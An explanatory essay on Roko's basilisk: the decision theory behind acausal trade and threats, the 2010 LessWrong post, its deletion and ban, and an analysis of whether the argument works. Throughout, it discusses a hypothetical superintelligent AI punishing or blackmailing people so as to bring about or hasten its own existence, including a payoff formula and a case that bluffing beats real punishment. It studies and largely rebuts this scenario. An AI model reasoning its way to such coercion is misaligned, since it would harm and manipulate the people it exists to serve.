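# Roko's basilisk and its effect on the discussion of acausal commitments

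## What an acausal commitment is, and the claim about the basilisk's effect

Roko's basilisk is an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the future of AI. Roko argued that a very powerful AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. People who had never thought of such an AI would be safe, so the argument seemed to endanger anyone who read it. The name refers to the basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. The story spread anyway and became a standing joke about people who worry about AI.

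Roko drew on a theory of how agents should act when they can predict one another but cannot communicate. Part of that theory concerns acausal commitments, which are policies that a civilisation might adopt towards agents it will never meet, because those agents may be able to work out its policy. Such policies might be impossible to undo, so they may belong on any list of decisions that humanity should not rush. The basilisk episode may have done harm by discouraging serious work on these commitments and so helping to keep them off such lists. Judging whether it did requires some decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

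### A dilemma against one's own copy

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without conferring, to cooperate or to defect. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, uses these payoffs in its article on the basilisk:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | $10 each | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
| You defect | You get $15, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

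A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get $1 each, but they would have got $10 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in another room, with the same information and the same way of reasoning. You both know that you will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each if you cooperate and $1 each if you defect. Cooperating looks plainly better. But causal decision theory, which says to choose the act whose causal effects are best, recommends defecting. Your choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, so the copy's move is a fixed fact, and defecting pays you more whichever move the copy makes. According to the Alignment Forum, this happens because the theory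 assumes that two choices are independent unless one causes the other, and so ignores the information that your opponent is a copy.

Timeless decision theory gives the other answer. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed that an agent regard its decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. His earlier forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, said to choose as though you controlled that output everywhere the computation runs, including in simulations. The copy in the other room runs the same computation as you, so you get $10 if the output is "cooperate" and $1 if it is "defect", even though no signal passes between the rooms. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out a later, related theory, compares such cases to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other,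 but someone who sees one show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 can be fairly sure what the other will show.

In August 2009, the cryptographer Wei Dai published a second proposal on LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, later called updateless decision theory. Dai pictured the universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps at several points. The agent finds every point where the program would call the algorithm with the input the agent has just received, then picks the output that makes the whole program run in the way the agent most prefers. The copy dilemma has two such calls, and "cooperate" is again the better output.

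The theory is unusual in how it handles new knowledge. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* entry, the best agent is the one with the best policy (a mapping from observations to actions), as estimated by its prior beliefs. One of Dai's examples is a game in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you know the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money, so a causal decision theorist refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and the same theorist would have seen the value of agreeing to it. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy it would have chosen before knowing the result.

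Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969), has a predictor in place of the copy. A predictor who is right 99% of the time sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted you would leave the transparent one behind. She has left, and you may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

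A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since their contents are already settled and taking both adds $1,000. Timeless and updateless agents take one box. On these numbers, people who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount, David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the copy dilemma, with the predictor's model of you playing the role of the copy. This extends the argument beyond exact copies, which are rare, to the more common case of agents who model each other fairly well.

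None of this is settled. Causal decision theory is the most popular view among specialists, according to the Alignment Forum. A critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends the causal answer even in a variant where both boxes are transparent. It argues that anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one, and that the wealth of those who take one box does not make their choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice should be about how well an agent fares. Someone who agrees with the review will see little point in the rest of the theory.

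### Trade, threats and precommitment without contact

The Alignment Forum's *acausal trade* entry defines the term as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may be unable to communicate or affect each other and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Ordinary trade, where each side hands something over because the other does, has reputation, retaliation or the courts to keep both sides honest, but acausal trade has none of these.

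Suppose one agent values time above all and another values space, and either may find itself in a universe rich in the resource the other values. There, it could achieve little for itself but a great deal for the other agent. Before either knows where it will land, both can expect to do better if each serves the other's goal when it lands in such a universe. An agent could try to take the benefit and then cheat, but the Alignment Forum's answer is that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this. That answer depends on how accurate the prediction is. The other requirements are also demanding, since each agent must give the other some real probability of existing and must be able to offer enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

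An acausal threat is an attempt to coerce an agent through its prediction of what the threatener would do, without any message. An ordinary extortionist has to send a message and make it credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how the threatener may carry out part of the threat to show resolve, and how the target may announce publicly that she will never give in, so that giving in would damage her credibility. Both moves require contact. The Alignment Forum explains acausal threats with two agents, Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, who lives later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly and is certain that he will one day exist, she is under pressure to leave the money before he exists. The pressure disappears if Bob follows causal decision theory. By his time, Alice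 has either left the money or not, so punishing her would waste resources, and she can see from his program that he won't do it.

In Roko's version, Bob is an AI whose goal is coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. Yudkowsky had proposed this as the goal a safe AI should pursue. Roko reasoned that an AI with such a benevolent goal would want to exist as early as possible, and would therefore have a motive to threaten people who could speed its arrival.

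Trade and threats both depend on precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may have no reason to perform when the time comes. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. It also describes the defects of the commitment devices familiar from economics: contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, and reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players. In a more unusual device, from Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, agents commit to their source code and inspect each other's programs before they interact, but this becomes unreliable if an agent can alter its code after the inspection. In the acausal case, neither side sees the other's code, so each has to infer it by reasoning.

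Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to show which situations call for this kind of reasoning. Before Newcomb's predictor has made her prediction, even a causal decision theorist would eagerly accept an offer to bind herself to taking one box. In a hypothetical world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, the same theorist would reject an offer to bind herself not to smoke. Her policy has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so the promise would not help her. Such a precommitment can help only if something else is reasoning about it.

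### Commitments a civilisation could make

An agent makes an acausal commitment when it binds itself to a policy on how to treat agents it cannot affect or communicate with, because those agents may predict or reason about the policy. The agent is usually a whole civilisation, or an AI acting on its behalf.

One example is a fixed policy towards threats. *Commitment races are a technical problem* describes a civilisation that simulates a hostile superintelligence to study it, and can then be extorted by it. The paper proposes that, before simulating anything, the civilisation should bind itself never to concede to a threat and to answer any harm with half as much harm to the aggressor. A threatener that reasons about such a civilisation will see that it has nothing to gain from threats.

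Another acausal commitment is a fixed policy of cooperating with distant civilisations. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from the copy dilemma and adds the idea from physics that the universe may be very large, or one of many. There would then be other civilisations whose reasoning resembles ours. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account, in the same sense that your copy is more likely to cooperate if you do. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a later explainer, states this as a standing rule that we act for the values of other agents who follow the rule wherever we can do so more efficiently than we can serve our own.

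One reason such a choice might be irreversible is that others need to be able to rely on it. If a civilisation could drop its refusal to concede as soon as a threat became painful, a threatener who foresaw this would go ahead and threaten. *Conditional Recall* states that, in general, a commitment has value only if others believe the agent will honour it. They have little reason to believe this if the agent can withdraw the commitment at will.

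The other reason is knowledge, as an ordinary bargain shows. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines two great powers, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the loser keeps 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, the gamble is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units, and both would much prefer an agreement to take 5,000 each. Once either power knows it will win, it no longer has a reason to agree, so the deal has to be made before then. Forethought is concerned with parties who can talk and sign treaties, but the same point applies to parties who cannot. A civilisation that has learned what a threatener would do, or which values prevail elsewhere, can no longer choose its policy in ignorance, and agents who predict it may treat it accordingly. On this argument, waiting to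 learn more can also close off options. But committing early risks fixing a policy on the basis of a mistake, and *The Commitment Races problem* warns that becoming updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once".

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the need for this locking. In their view, an agent with the right decision theory needs no binding precommitments because it can adopt the best disposition on the spot. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reaches the same recommendations by treating them as "cooperating with your past self". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a civilisation need not bind itself in advance. But it would still have to be an agent that others could expect to follow the theory, and a human civilisation is a poor candidate because its governments and opinions change. An AI might be a better candidate, in which case the step that is hard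 to undo would be choosing which decision procedure to build into it.

It is also doubtful that humans can make such commitments at all. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for readers frightened by the subject, argues that acausal extortion does not work on humans because nobody can model a future AI in nearly enough detail. A commenter accepted this for the present but worried that it would no longer hold once advanced AI exists.

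### Information hazards, chilling effects and the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* warns against some common misreadings of this definition. The information must be true, but the harm may never happen, and it need not fall on the person who learns the information. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, for example, mostly endangers other people. Bostrom also counts cases where the facts are already public and drawing attention to them does the damage. By this definition, Roko's argument was an information hazard only if it was at least partly right. A moderator who thinks it is wrong, but fears that a repaired version might be right, is dealing at most with a potential hazard.

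A chilling effect occurs when people avoid legitimate discussion for fear of sanction, ridicule or harm. The basilisk's effect is hard to assess, in large part because the same silence can be sensible caution about a hazard or a loss to research, depending on what people would have said.

The claim about that effect also involves lists of irreversible choices, meaning published inventories of decisions around advanced AI that could not be undone and that their authors want made carefully or postponed. It has three links:

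1. The episode raised the cost of discussing acausal reasoning, through the deletion and ban, through ridicule, and through caution about dangerous ideas.
2. As a result, people did less analysis of acausal commitments, or worse analysis.
3. Authors of lists of irreversible choices therefore left the subject out.

Several kinds of evidence would support link 1: moderators removing posts on decision theory that went beyond the basilisk itself, written rules against the subject, or testimony from people who kept quiet. Ridicule of the basilisk is easy to find. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 blog post, calls the argument "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong. But this mockery supports the link only if it spread to acausal reasoning in general, and open discussion of acausal trade in the same years, by people with reputations to lose, would count against it. Arguments reported on the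 Alignment Forum go both ways. Peter Hurford thinks that advancing too many odd ideas at once makes people less likely to consider any of them, while Ozy Frantz answers that looking odd attracts an audience open to unusual ideas. The ban also drew outside attention to the topic, so more people have probably heard of acausal threats, many of them as a joke.

Link 2 is the hardest to test, because testing it means comparing what people wrote with what they would have written without the ban. Reports of abandoned projects would support it, as would a fall in output that neighbouring subjects did not share, or published errors that freer discussion would probably have caught. Growing output after 2010 would be evidence against it, especially if it came from people who lived through the episode. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* mentions about 100 acquaintances who take acausal trade seriously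 and are calm about it, but this is weak evidence because most of them spend their time on other things.

Neglect can also have causes unrelated to the basilisk. The subject is difficult, and few people have the training for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of cooperation with distant civilisations lists work from 2017 to 2025 and notes that the topic is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities, which could be true of any topic. Yudkowsky held that any acausal trade worth doing should be left to a friendly AI, which is a reason to neglect the topic on its merits. He gave this reason in the same comment in which he announced the ban, so the causes are hard to separate.

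The best evidence for link 3 would be an author's admission that they left out acausal commitments because of the association with the basilisk, or an earlier draft that included them. Absence from a list proves little by itself, but it would be stronger evidence if the list included other topics that are just as speculative. The link would be weakened by a list that does include acausal commitments, an author who had never heard of the basilisk, or an author whose stated scope was laws and treaties for the next few years.

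If link 1 fails, the whole claim fails. Part of the claim could still hold without link 2, because an author might know of plenty of good analysis and still drop the subject for fear of looking foolish.

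## The 2010 post, its deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and its comments within hours, so any reconstruction of the episode has to rely on saved copies, what the participants wrote later, and hostile accounts. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, has the fullest collection of dates and quotations. RationalWiki's editors dislike LessWrong, but they quote the documents at length, so the article is useful for the order of events, though less reliable on what LessWrong's members believed.

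### Roko's post of 23 July 2010

Roko was a prolific and respected member of LessWrong. According to RationalWiki, he was also an intern at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another member, Stuart Armstrong, had written about acausal threats on the forum before Roko did. Armstrong's March 2010 post on "acausal blackmail" drew on Yudkowsky's account of timeless decision theory at an SIAI workshop.

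On 22 July Roko posted "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about the strain that working to prevent human extinction puts on people's private lives. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". In the passage that became famous, which is only part of this second post, Roko supposed that a superintelligent AI arrives and that things go well. He suggested that such an AI might have precommitted to punish people who had known about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would lead donors to give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

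As a perverse result, people who had ignored the problem would enjoy a pleasant future, while many of those who had worked on it, perhaps the less generous half, would suffer. A donor could try to escape by giving more, but Roko thought that anyone reasoning this way was "even more likely" to be a target, since such a threat can only influence someone who has thought about it. He called the punishment unjust but very utilitarian.

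The trick in the post's title was Roko's proposed way to escape the AI's threat. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended on the forum, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. If you buy a lottery ticket, some version of you wins. Roko proposed that donors buy a ticket and commit to giving away any winnings, so that in at least one branch they would hand over a fortune. He thought this would count as keeping their side of the bargain with the AI. He answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this.

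Roko drew his larger conclusion in the comments. One reader objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates rather than donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted SIAI to replace coherent extrapolated volition, its proposed goal for a safe AI, with something that could not use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce existential risk. He was therefore arguing against building the AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, but many later retellings wrongly present the post as a demand for money or obedience.

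### Yudkowsky's reply and the deletion

Yudkowsky answered in the thread, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. At the top of his reply he quoted a sentence in which Roko had reported that one person at SIAI was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. (At least one later critic took this sentence for Yudkowsky's own.)

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only if its victim thinks about it in enough detail. He therefore thought it safest not to think about such blackmailers in detail, but Roko had just invited a public forum to do so. Yudkowsky thought people should obviously take part in beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. But he conceded that nobody could yet prove this formally, because timeless decision theory was not well enough worked out.

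Yudkowsky said he banned the post because it might give people horrible nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. He immediately qualified the second reason, writing that he doubted anyone foolish enough to think about such superintelligences knew the necessary detail, and that he was not sure he knew it himself.

These reasons justify different bans. A moderator who wants to prevent nightmares should remove frightening stories, whether or not the theory behind them is sound, and can leave dry analysis alone. But if the danger is that detailed thought gives a superintelligence a motive, careful analysis is the most dangerous thing to post, because it supplies the detail. Only the second kind of ban would directly discourage research on acausal threats.

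Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to RationalWiki. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". This would have been enough to close the thread, he wrote, even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case". He told members to stop discussing "the banned topic" and said he would ban any comment on it. He did not define the topic, so members who wanted to write about acausal threats in general had to guess whether the ban applied.

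Yudkowsky may not have deleted the post against Roko's wishes. A reader who had seen the post wrote on LessWrong that Roko, after some discussion, seemed to agree that spreading the idea posed a real danger. In December another participant assumed that Roko had wanted the post taken down. Still, Roko left the site after the deletion and removed all his other posts and comments, which suggests that the rebuke upset him.

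### How many people it distressed

The only specific report of distress from July 2010 is Roko's sentence about the person at SIAI. He said this person wished to remain anonymous, and nobody else has described the case in detail. Yudkowsky's "at least some readers" implies more than one, but he gave no number and may have been including the person Roko mentioned.

RationalWiki's article on the basilisk says that it was created because distressed LessWrong readers later emailed RationalWiki's editors for help, as LessWrong refused to discuss the idea. The article points to one example on the forum and does not say how many people wrote privately. It also says that commenters on the original post found the reasoning compelling and feared that reading it had put them in danger. Elsewhere, it says that the comments contained extensive refutations, and that the deletion unfortunately kept worried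 readers from seeing them. Both could be true of a long thread, but most of the commenters seem to have rejected the argument.

Some readers defended the ban. In another LessWrong thread about the deletion, one who had read the post said it carried two dangers, one unlikely but extremely bad and the other milder but already visible in the post, presumably the nightmares. Another had seen Yudkowsky call the post dangerous and was willing to take his word because he knew far more about AI than the reader did. Someone else urged newcomers to stop reading the thread and put part of the warning in a simple cipher. A sceptic replied that nobody could estimate how much a forum post changed the risk of a hostile AI, or even whether it raised or lowered that risk, and that deleting posts on such grounds made the community look like "paranoid nutjobs".

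Very few people are known to have suffered: one anonymous person reported at second hand, an unknown number of correspondents, and, by his own later account, Roko. That doesn't make the concern unreasonable, because a moderator who learns that a post has given someone nightmares has a reason to remove it that has nothing to do with decision theory.

### The arguments of December 2010

Roko returned briefly in December, under the name Formallyknownasroko, in a thread about careers in research. On 9 December he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and had never followed the link that first led him to read about the future of AI. He regretted acquiring tools with which a moment's carelessness could do him so much harm. He put the probability of that harm at something like 1 in 500, which he considered small but not very small.

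Another comment in the thread is almost certainly his, since the commenter describes having gone to SIAI and Oxford to learn more. He distinguished the knowledge Yudkowsky had censored from knowledge he himself had never posted and knowledge others had never trusted him with. He thought those people were right to keep it to themselves, because an altruist would expect publishing it to do harm. This suggests that some people were withholding ideas by choice, without a moderator's involvement. But he didn't say what the ideas were, so they may have had little to do with acausal commitments.

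The same thread started a dispute about censorship. One member discovered that their long comment had disappeared only because they went to check, and said they would otherwise have assumed nobody found it interesting. They asked for "precise censorship", meaning that moderators should tell people which parts to take out. Another member then reposted a deleted comment without its details of the banned post. The remaining text was an attack on the ban, including a complaint that LessWrong had become the sort of place where posts "get disappeared". This version stayed up and people argued with it. In this case, at least, the moderators were removing the content of Roko's argument but tolerating criticism of themselves.

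On 10 December a user called waitingforgodel escalated the dispute with a post called *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (karma is the forum's score for how members vote on one another's writing). He wrote that seven weeks earlier he had precommitted to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever someone censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had now done so, and within twenty minutes waitingforgodel had emailed right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation, which by his own estimate carried out the threat.

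In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel defended himself by imagining a new law that fines drivers $100 for not wearing a seat belt, and asked whether this is blackmail. A driver must either accept the inconvenience or risk the fine, and obeying may lead lawmakers to expect obedience to their next law. He implied that if a legislature may announce a penalty in advance, so may he. He was using a precommitted threat to protest the suppression of a post about precommitted threats, and Yudkowsky followed his own theory and did not give in. One member pointed out that anything that really raised the risk by one in a million would involve a major crime or the abuse of political office, and that waitingforgodel simply had a right to send emails. The next day another member started a thread asking whether the forum should have a public censorship policy.

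### The roommate's account

The most informative account that month came from a commenter who had shared a home with Roko in Oxford while visiting the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He was apparently Carl Shulman, since another participant in the thread calls him Carl. When asked whether he understood the mathematics behind the deleted post, the commenter answered that Roko had based it on "(garbled versions of) some work I had been doing" at the institute. He said the two had discussed the work while he was trying to solve some difficult sub-problems.

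So at least one person outside LessWrong was researching acausal reasoning before the scandal, and the public saw a distorted version of that research. The roommate did not say whether he continued the work or meant to publish it. If he dropped it because of the uproar, that would be the kind of loss that the claim about the basilisk's effect requires, but nothing he wrote suggests that he did.

The roommate sympathized with Yudkowsky's motives. He said that Yudkowsky had held views on the issue beforehand, that it extended beyond badly designed friendly AIs, and that Yudkowsky had knowingly accepted bad publicity for SIAI to protect readers. The roommate himself thought that learning the idea would, on balance, be bad for the overwhelming majority of people because of a small probability of a large harm, though he called this estimate unstable.

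Even so, he thought the deletion was clearly a mistake. It had caused more alarm than anyone expected, and he believed that more people had read and thought about the content than if Yudkowsky had left it alone. He gave no figures, but he had little reason to exaggerate the deletion's failure, since he agreed with its aim and knew the people involved. He added that Yudkowsky recognised the mistake. Another participant doubted this, having read Yudkowsky's comments to mean that keeping the post out of sight mattered most, even if it couldn't be done quietly. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky later called the removal "a huge mistake".

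The questioner also worried that more bans would follow. The roommate thought for half an hour and could not find another topic with the same features. He offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, excluding cases such as spam, threats and illegal activity. He would expect to lose money at those odds unless he was at least 91% sure. He still thought the fear and uncertainty around the existing ban were doing harm.

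### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2014

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of his motives on Reddit in 2014, after the story had reached the press. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He was shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko himself believed would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it. Yudkowsky had never believed that an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would behave as Roko described, but he had immediately thought of the whole class of similar scenarios and feared that some unknown variant might work. Since none of these ideas could do a reader any good, he saw no reason to keep the post up, however unlikely the danger.

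This is hard to reconcile with parts of the 2010 reply, where he wrote that what Roko had done "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to commit terrible acts as blackmail. In that sentence he was describing what Roko had already posted, and he did not mention unknown variants. In his deletion notice, he wrote only that the claims were "hopefully" false. A reader in 2010 could fairly conclude that he took the danger seriously. The later explanation is less reliable because he wrote it after four years of ridicule.

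The accounts agree on the main point, though. In 2010 Yudkowsky was writing about distant superintelligences in general, and he expected a friendly AI to cancel out blackmail rather than practise it. He never endorsed the idea that SIAI's own AI would punish its donors. The roommate's comment supports him here, because it dates from December 2010, well before Yudkowsky had a public reputation to repair on this subject. It also describes his concern as broader than friendly AIs that had gone wrong. He most likely rejected Roko's scenario from the start, but in 2010 he took the possibility that something close to it was dangerous more seriously than his later tone suggests.

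The 2014 account makes Yudkowsky look less credulous, but it also widens the ban's intended scope. If he had been worried only about Roko's scenario, he could have let people refute it. But he was worried about variants too, and a refutation could do harm by showing someone what needed repairing. Even in 2014, he explained "with some reluctance" why the argument fails, and he held that people with expert knowledge of a potential information hazard should never discuss it, not even to say why a particular version doesn't work. Anyone who followed this advice would have avoided the theory of acausal threats altogether. This gives real support to the claim that the episode made acausal reasoning harder to discuss, at least for threats from superintelligences. The advice has much less bearing on acausal cooperation, since Yudkowsky had spoken well of beneficial trades in the same reply that announced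 the ban.

### Enforcement and the end of the ban

The moderators enforced the ban in bursts, which according to RationalWiki left pages full of "comment deleted" markers. Its editors say the deleted comments were mostly counterarguments. Members wrote about the subject cryptically, and in 2012 some still would not speak of it aloud to a visiting journalist. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and argued about the basilisk there himself. By then he was content for people to discuss it outside LessWrong.

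Much related discussion stayed on LessWrong throughout the ban. The December 2010 arguments remained readable, including an exchange in which one member said that Roko's post was simply wrong and another asked how he could know, given the state of decision theory. Armstrong's post on acausal blackmail also seems to have survived, since RationalWiki links to it on LessWrong but has to cite Roko's from a saved copy. No decision theory post unrelated to the basilisk is known to have been deleted. This counts against the idea that the moderators suppressed discussion of acausal reasoning as a whole.

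This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because nobody has published a log of what the moderators removed. They sometimes deleted comments without telling the commenter, so some commenters may never have found out. A useful analysis of how to commit to resisting threats could have disappeared this way without leaving a trace.

By November 2014 the ban was barely in effect. On the 21st the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and a member opened a LessWrong thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, that drew more than 200 comments. People joked about the basilisk and linked to Yudkowsky's explanations on Reddit. Several criticised his handling of it. One thought he should have used Roko's post as a teaching moment, and another argued that he could hardly complain about people learning the story from RationalWiki when he had censored discussion on LessWrong for years. Someone proposed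 selling plush basilisks to raise money for his institute.

Yudkowsky took part in the thread and left it up. A commenter there accused him of expelling people without warning from LessWrong's Facebook group after they discussed a press article about the basilisk. Yudkowsky replied that he had removed everyone he saw making stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them. The commenter complained that he had never learned what he had done wrong. Someone in his position might well have decided to avoid the subject, even though Yudkowsky's stated reason for the removals was poor comments, not decision theory.

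Almost a year later, on 5 October 2015, a LessWrong post announced that the ban was no longer in effect and directed readers to a new wiki page on Roko's argument and its aftermath. The post gave no date for the end of the ban. It attributed much of the mythology around the basilisk to the ban, which for several years had left members little opportunity to explain their actual views. Moderators could still delete "particularly low-quality discussions" of the topic.

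## Does the basilisk argument work?

Roko's argument has six premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. A superintelligent AI of the kind Roko described will one day exist.
2. It will reason acausally, so it will care what people in its past predicted it would do.
3. By threatening those people, it makes its own existence more likely or brings it forward.
4. They can model the AI well enough for the threat to influence them.
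5. The AI would carry out the punishment.
6. Its values permit this.

### The AI, its values and its way of reasoning

Roko's argument assumed a superintelligence built on coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody knows how to build one, and the first superintelligence may well have some other goal. Later defenders of the argument therefore drop the benevolent goal and assume only that the AI wants to exist. That is easier to believe, but if the AI's goals are otherwise unknown, people can't tell what would count as helping it. In Roko's version, they knew it wanted them to give money for reducing existential risk.

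Defenders also drop the benevolent goal because it is hard to reconcile with torture. Roko's best reply is that if a benevolent AI could prevent thousands of deaths a day, the lives saved if it arrived a week earlier might outweigh the suffering of the people it punished, and a strict utilitarian could accept this. But coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to track what people would want on reflection, and most people who object to torturing some people to motivate others would presumably still object after more thought. Roko's reply works better as a warning against building a crude utilitarian AI, which is close to the point he was trying to make.

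Roko's argument requires an AI whose designers gave it a timeless or updateless decision theory, or one that came to accept such a theory by reflection. An AI that follows causal decision theory won't punish anyone for the past. It might see the advantage of being predictable and rewrite itself so that it always carries out its threats, but only to influence predictions that others make after the rewrite, since the rewrite can't cause anything earlier. It would still not punish people for what they did before it existed.

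It is unclear how likely a future AI is to follow an acausal decision theory. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that there is no clear selection pressure towards such theories. Their supporters often claim that agents who follow them end up richer. DiGiovanni answers that a causal decision theorist who expects to meet a Newcomb-like problem can commit in advance to taking one box, and so collect the same money. He adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding it, produce causal behaviour in these problems. Philosophers haven't converged on an acausal theory either. A philosophy journal rejected a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and *On Functional Decision Theory* began as a referee's report on that paper.

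Anyone who thinks you should cooperate with a copy of yourself in the prisoner's dilemma can't dismiss the basilisk just because the past is fixed. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2014, noting that most arguments against defecting in the dilemma also count against this objection. People who share his view of decision theory therefore need a better objection.

### When a threat pays

Suppose an AI considers a policy of punishing everyone who knew it might exist and did not help. Let q be the chance that a given person helps if the AI has this policy, and q0 the chance that they help without it. B is what the AI gains from one person's help, and k is what it costs to punish one person. Under the policy, the AI can expect to gain qB in help and to spend (1 - q)k on punishing people who refuse. Without the policy, it can expect q0B. The threat pays only if

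(q - q0)B > (1 - q)k

If B = 100, nobody would help without the threat, and one person in a thousand gives in to it, then q - q0 = 0.001 and the left side is 0.1. If k, the AI's loss from punishing someone, is 1, the right side is 0.999, and the AI loses about ten times what it gains. If k is 0.01, the right side is just under 0.01, and the threat is worthwhile. The AI breaks even when k is about 0.1.

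With these numbers, the common objection that punishing people would waste resources succeeds when k is 1 and fails when k is 0.01. Nobody knows how k would compare with B for an AI that controlled a galaxy's resources, and k might be tiny. The AI could also use fewer resources by punishing only a few people chosen at random, although this would frighten fewer people into helping. We therefore can't decide whether the argument works by considering only the resources that punishment would use.

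The difference between q and q0 matters more. It is zero for a causal decision theorist and probably small for an acausal AI. Few people have heard of the argument, most who have heard it reject it, and some would oppose building an AI that they expected to torture people. But a small difference may be enough if B is very large, as it could be for a benevolent AI that would save many lives by arriving a little sooner. A convincing objection has to show that real punishment would bring the AI no extra help at all.

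### Why an AI would rather bluff

In his 2014 account, Yudkowsky objected that an AI that wants to blackmail you does best if you believe it will punish you, but it then uses no resources to do so. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by persuading the other to cooperate and then defecting.

The example above shows why this is a stronger point than the resources that punishment uses up. With k at 0.01, the AI expects to gain 0.1 in help and use about 0.01 on punishment, for a net gain of 0.09. An AI that people wrongly expect to punish them gets the same help and keeps the full 0.1. A bluff is therefore better for the AI than a real threat, even where a real threat is better than no threat. Punishing people makes sense only if they would be less willing to help a bluffer, which requires them to be able to tell a bluffer from an AI that would carry out its threat.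 If they can't, q is the same in both cases and real punishment gains the AI nothing, however large B is.

This is why the premise about modelling the AI matters. In the example of Alice and Bob, Alice knows Bob's program exactly, so she can see whether he would really punish her. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

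Research on programs that read each other suggests how demanding the requirement is. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Tennenholtz's original method is brittle because it depends on an exact match between the programs. Later researchers have relaxed this condition. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that mechanisms for conditional commitments, such as "I will cooperate if you commit to cooperating", require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. These programs exist at the same time and have code to read, but a person worrying about a future AI has nothing to inspect.

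Someone with only a rough model of a superintelligence can't tell whether it would really punish them or merely benefit from their fear, because both kinds of AI have the same reason to seem frightening. A defender of the basilisk can reply that a beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can safely predict that it will give up a pawn rather than its queen. Perhaps we can predict in the same way that a superintelligence will use threats if they benefit it. But the beginner knows the rules of chess, and people have watched such programs play many games, whereas no one has observed a superintelligence.

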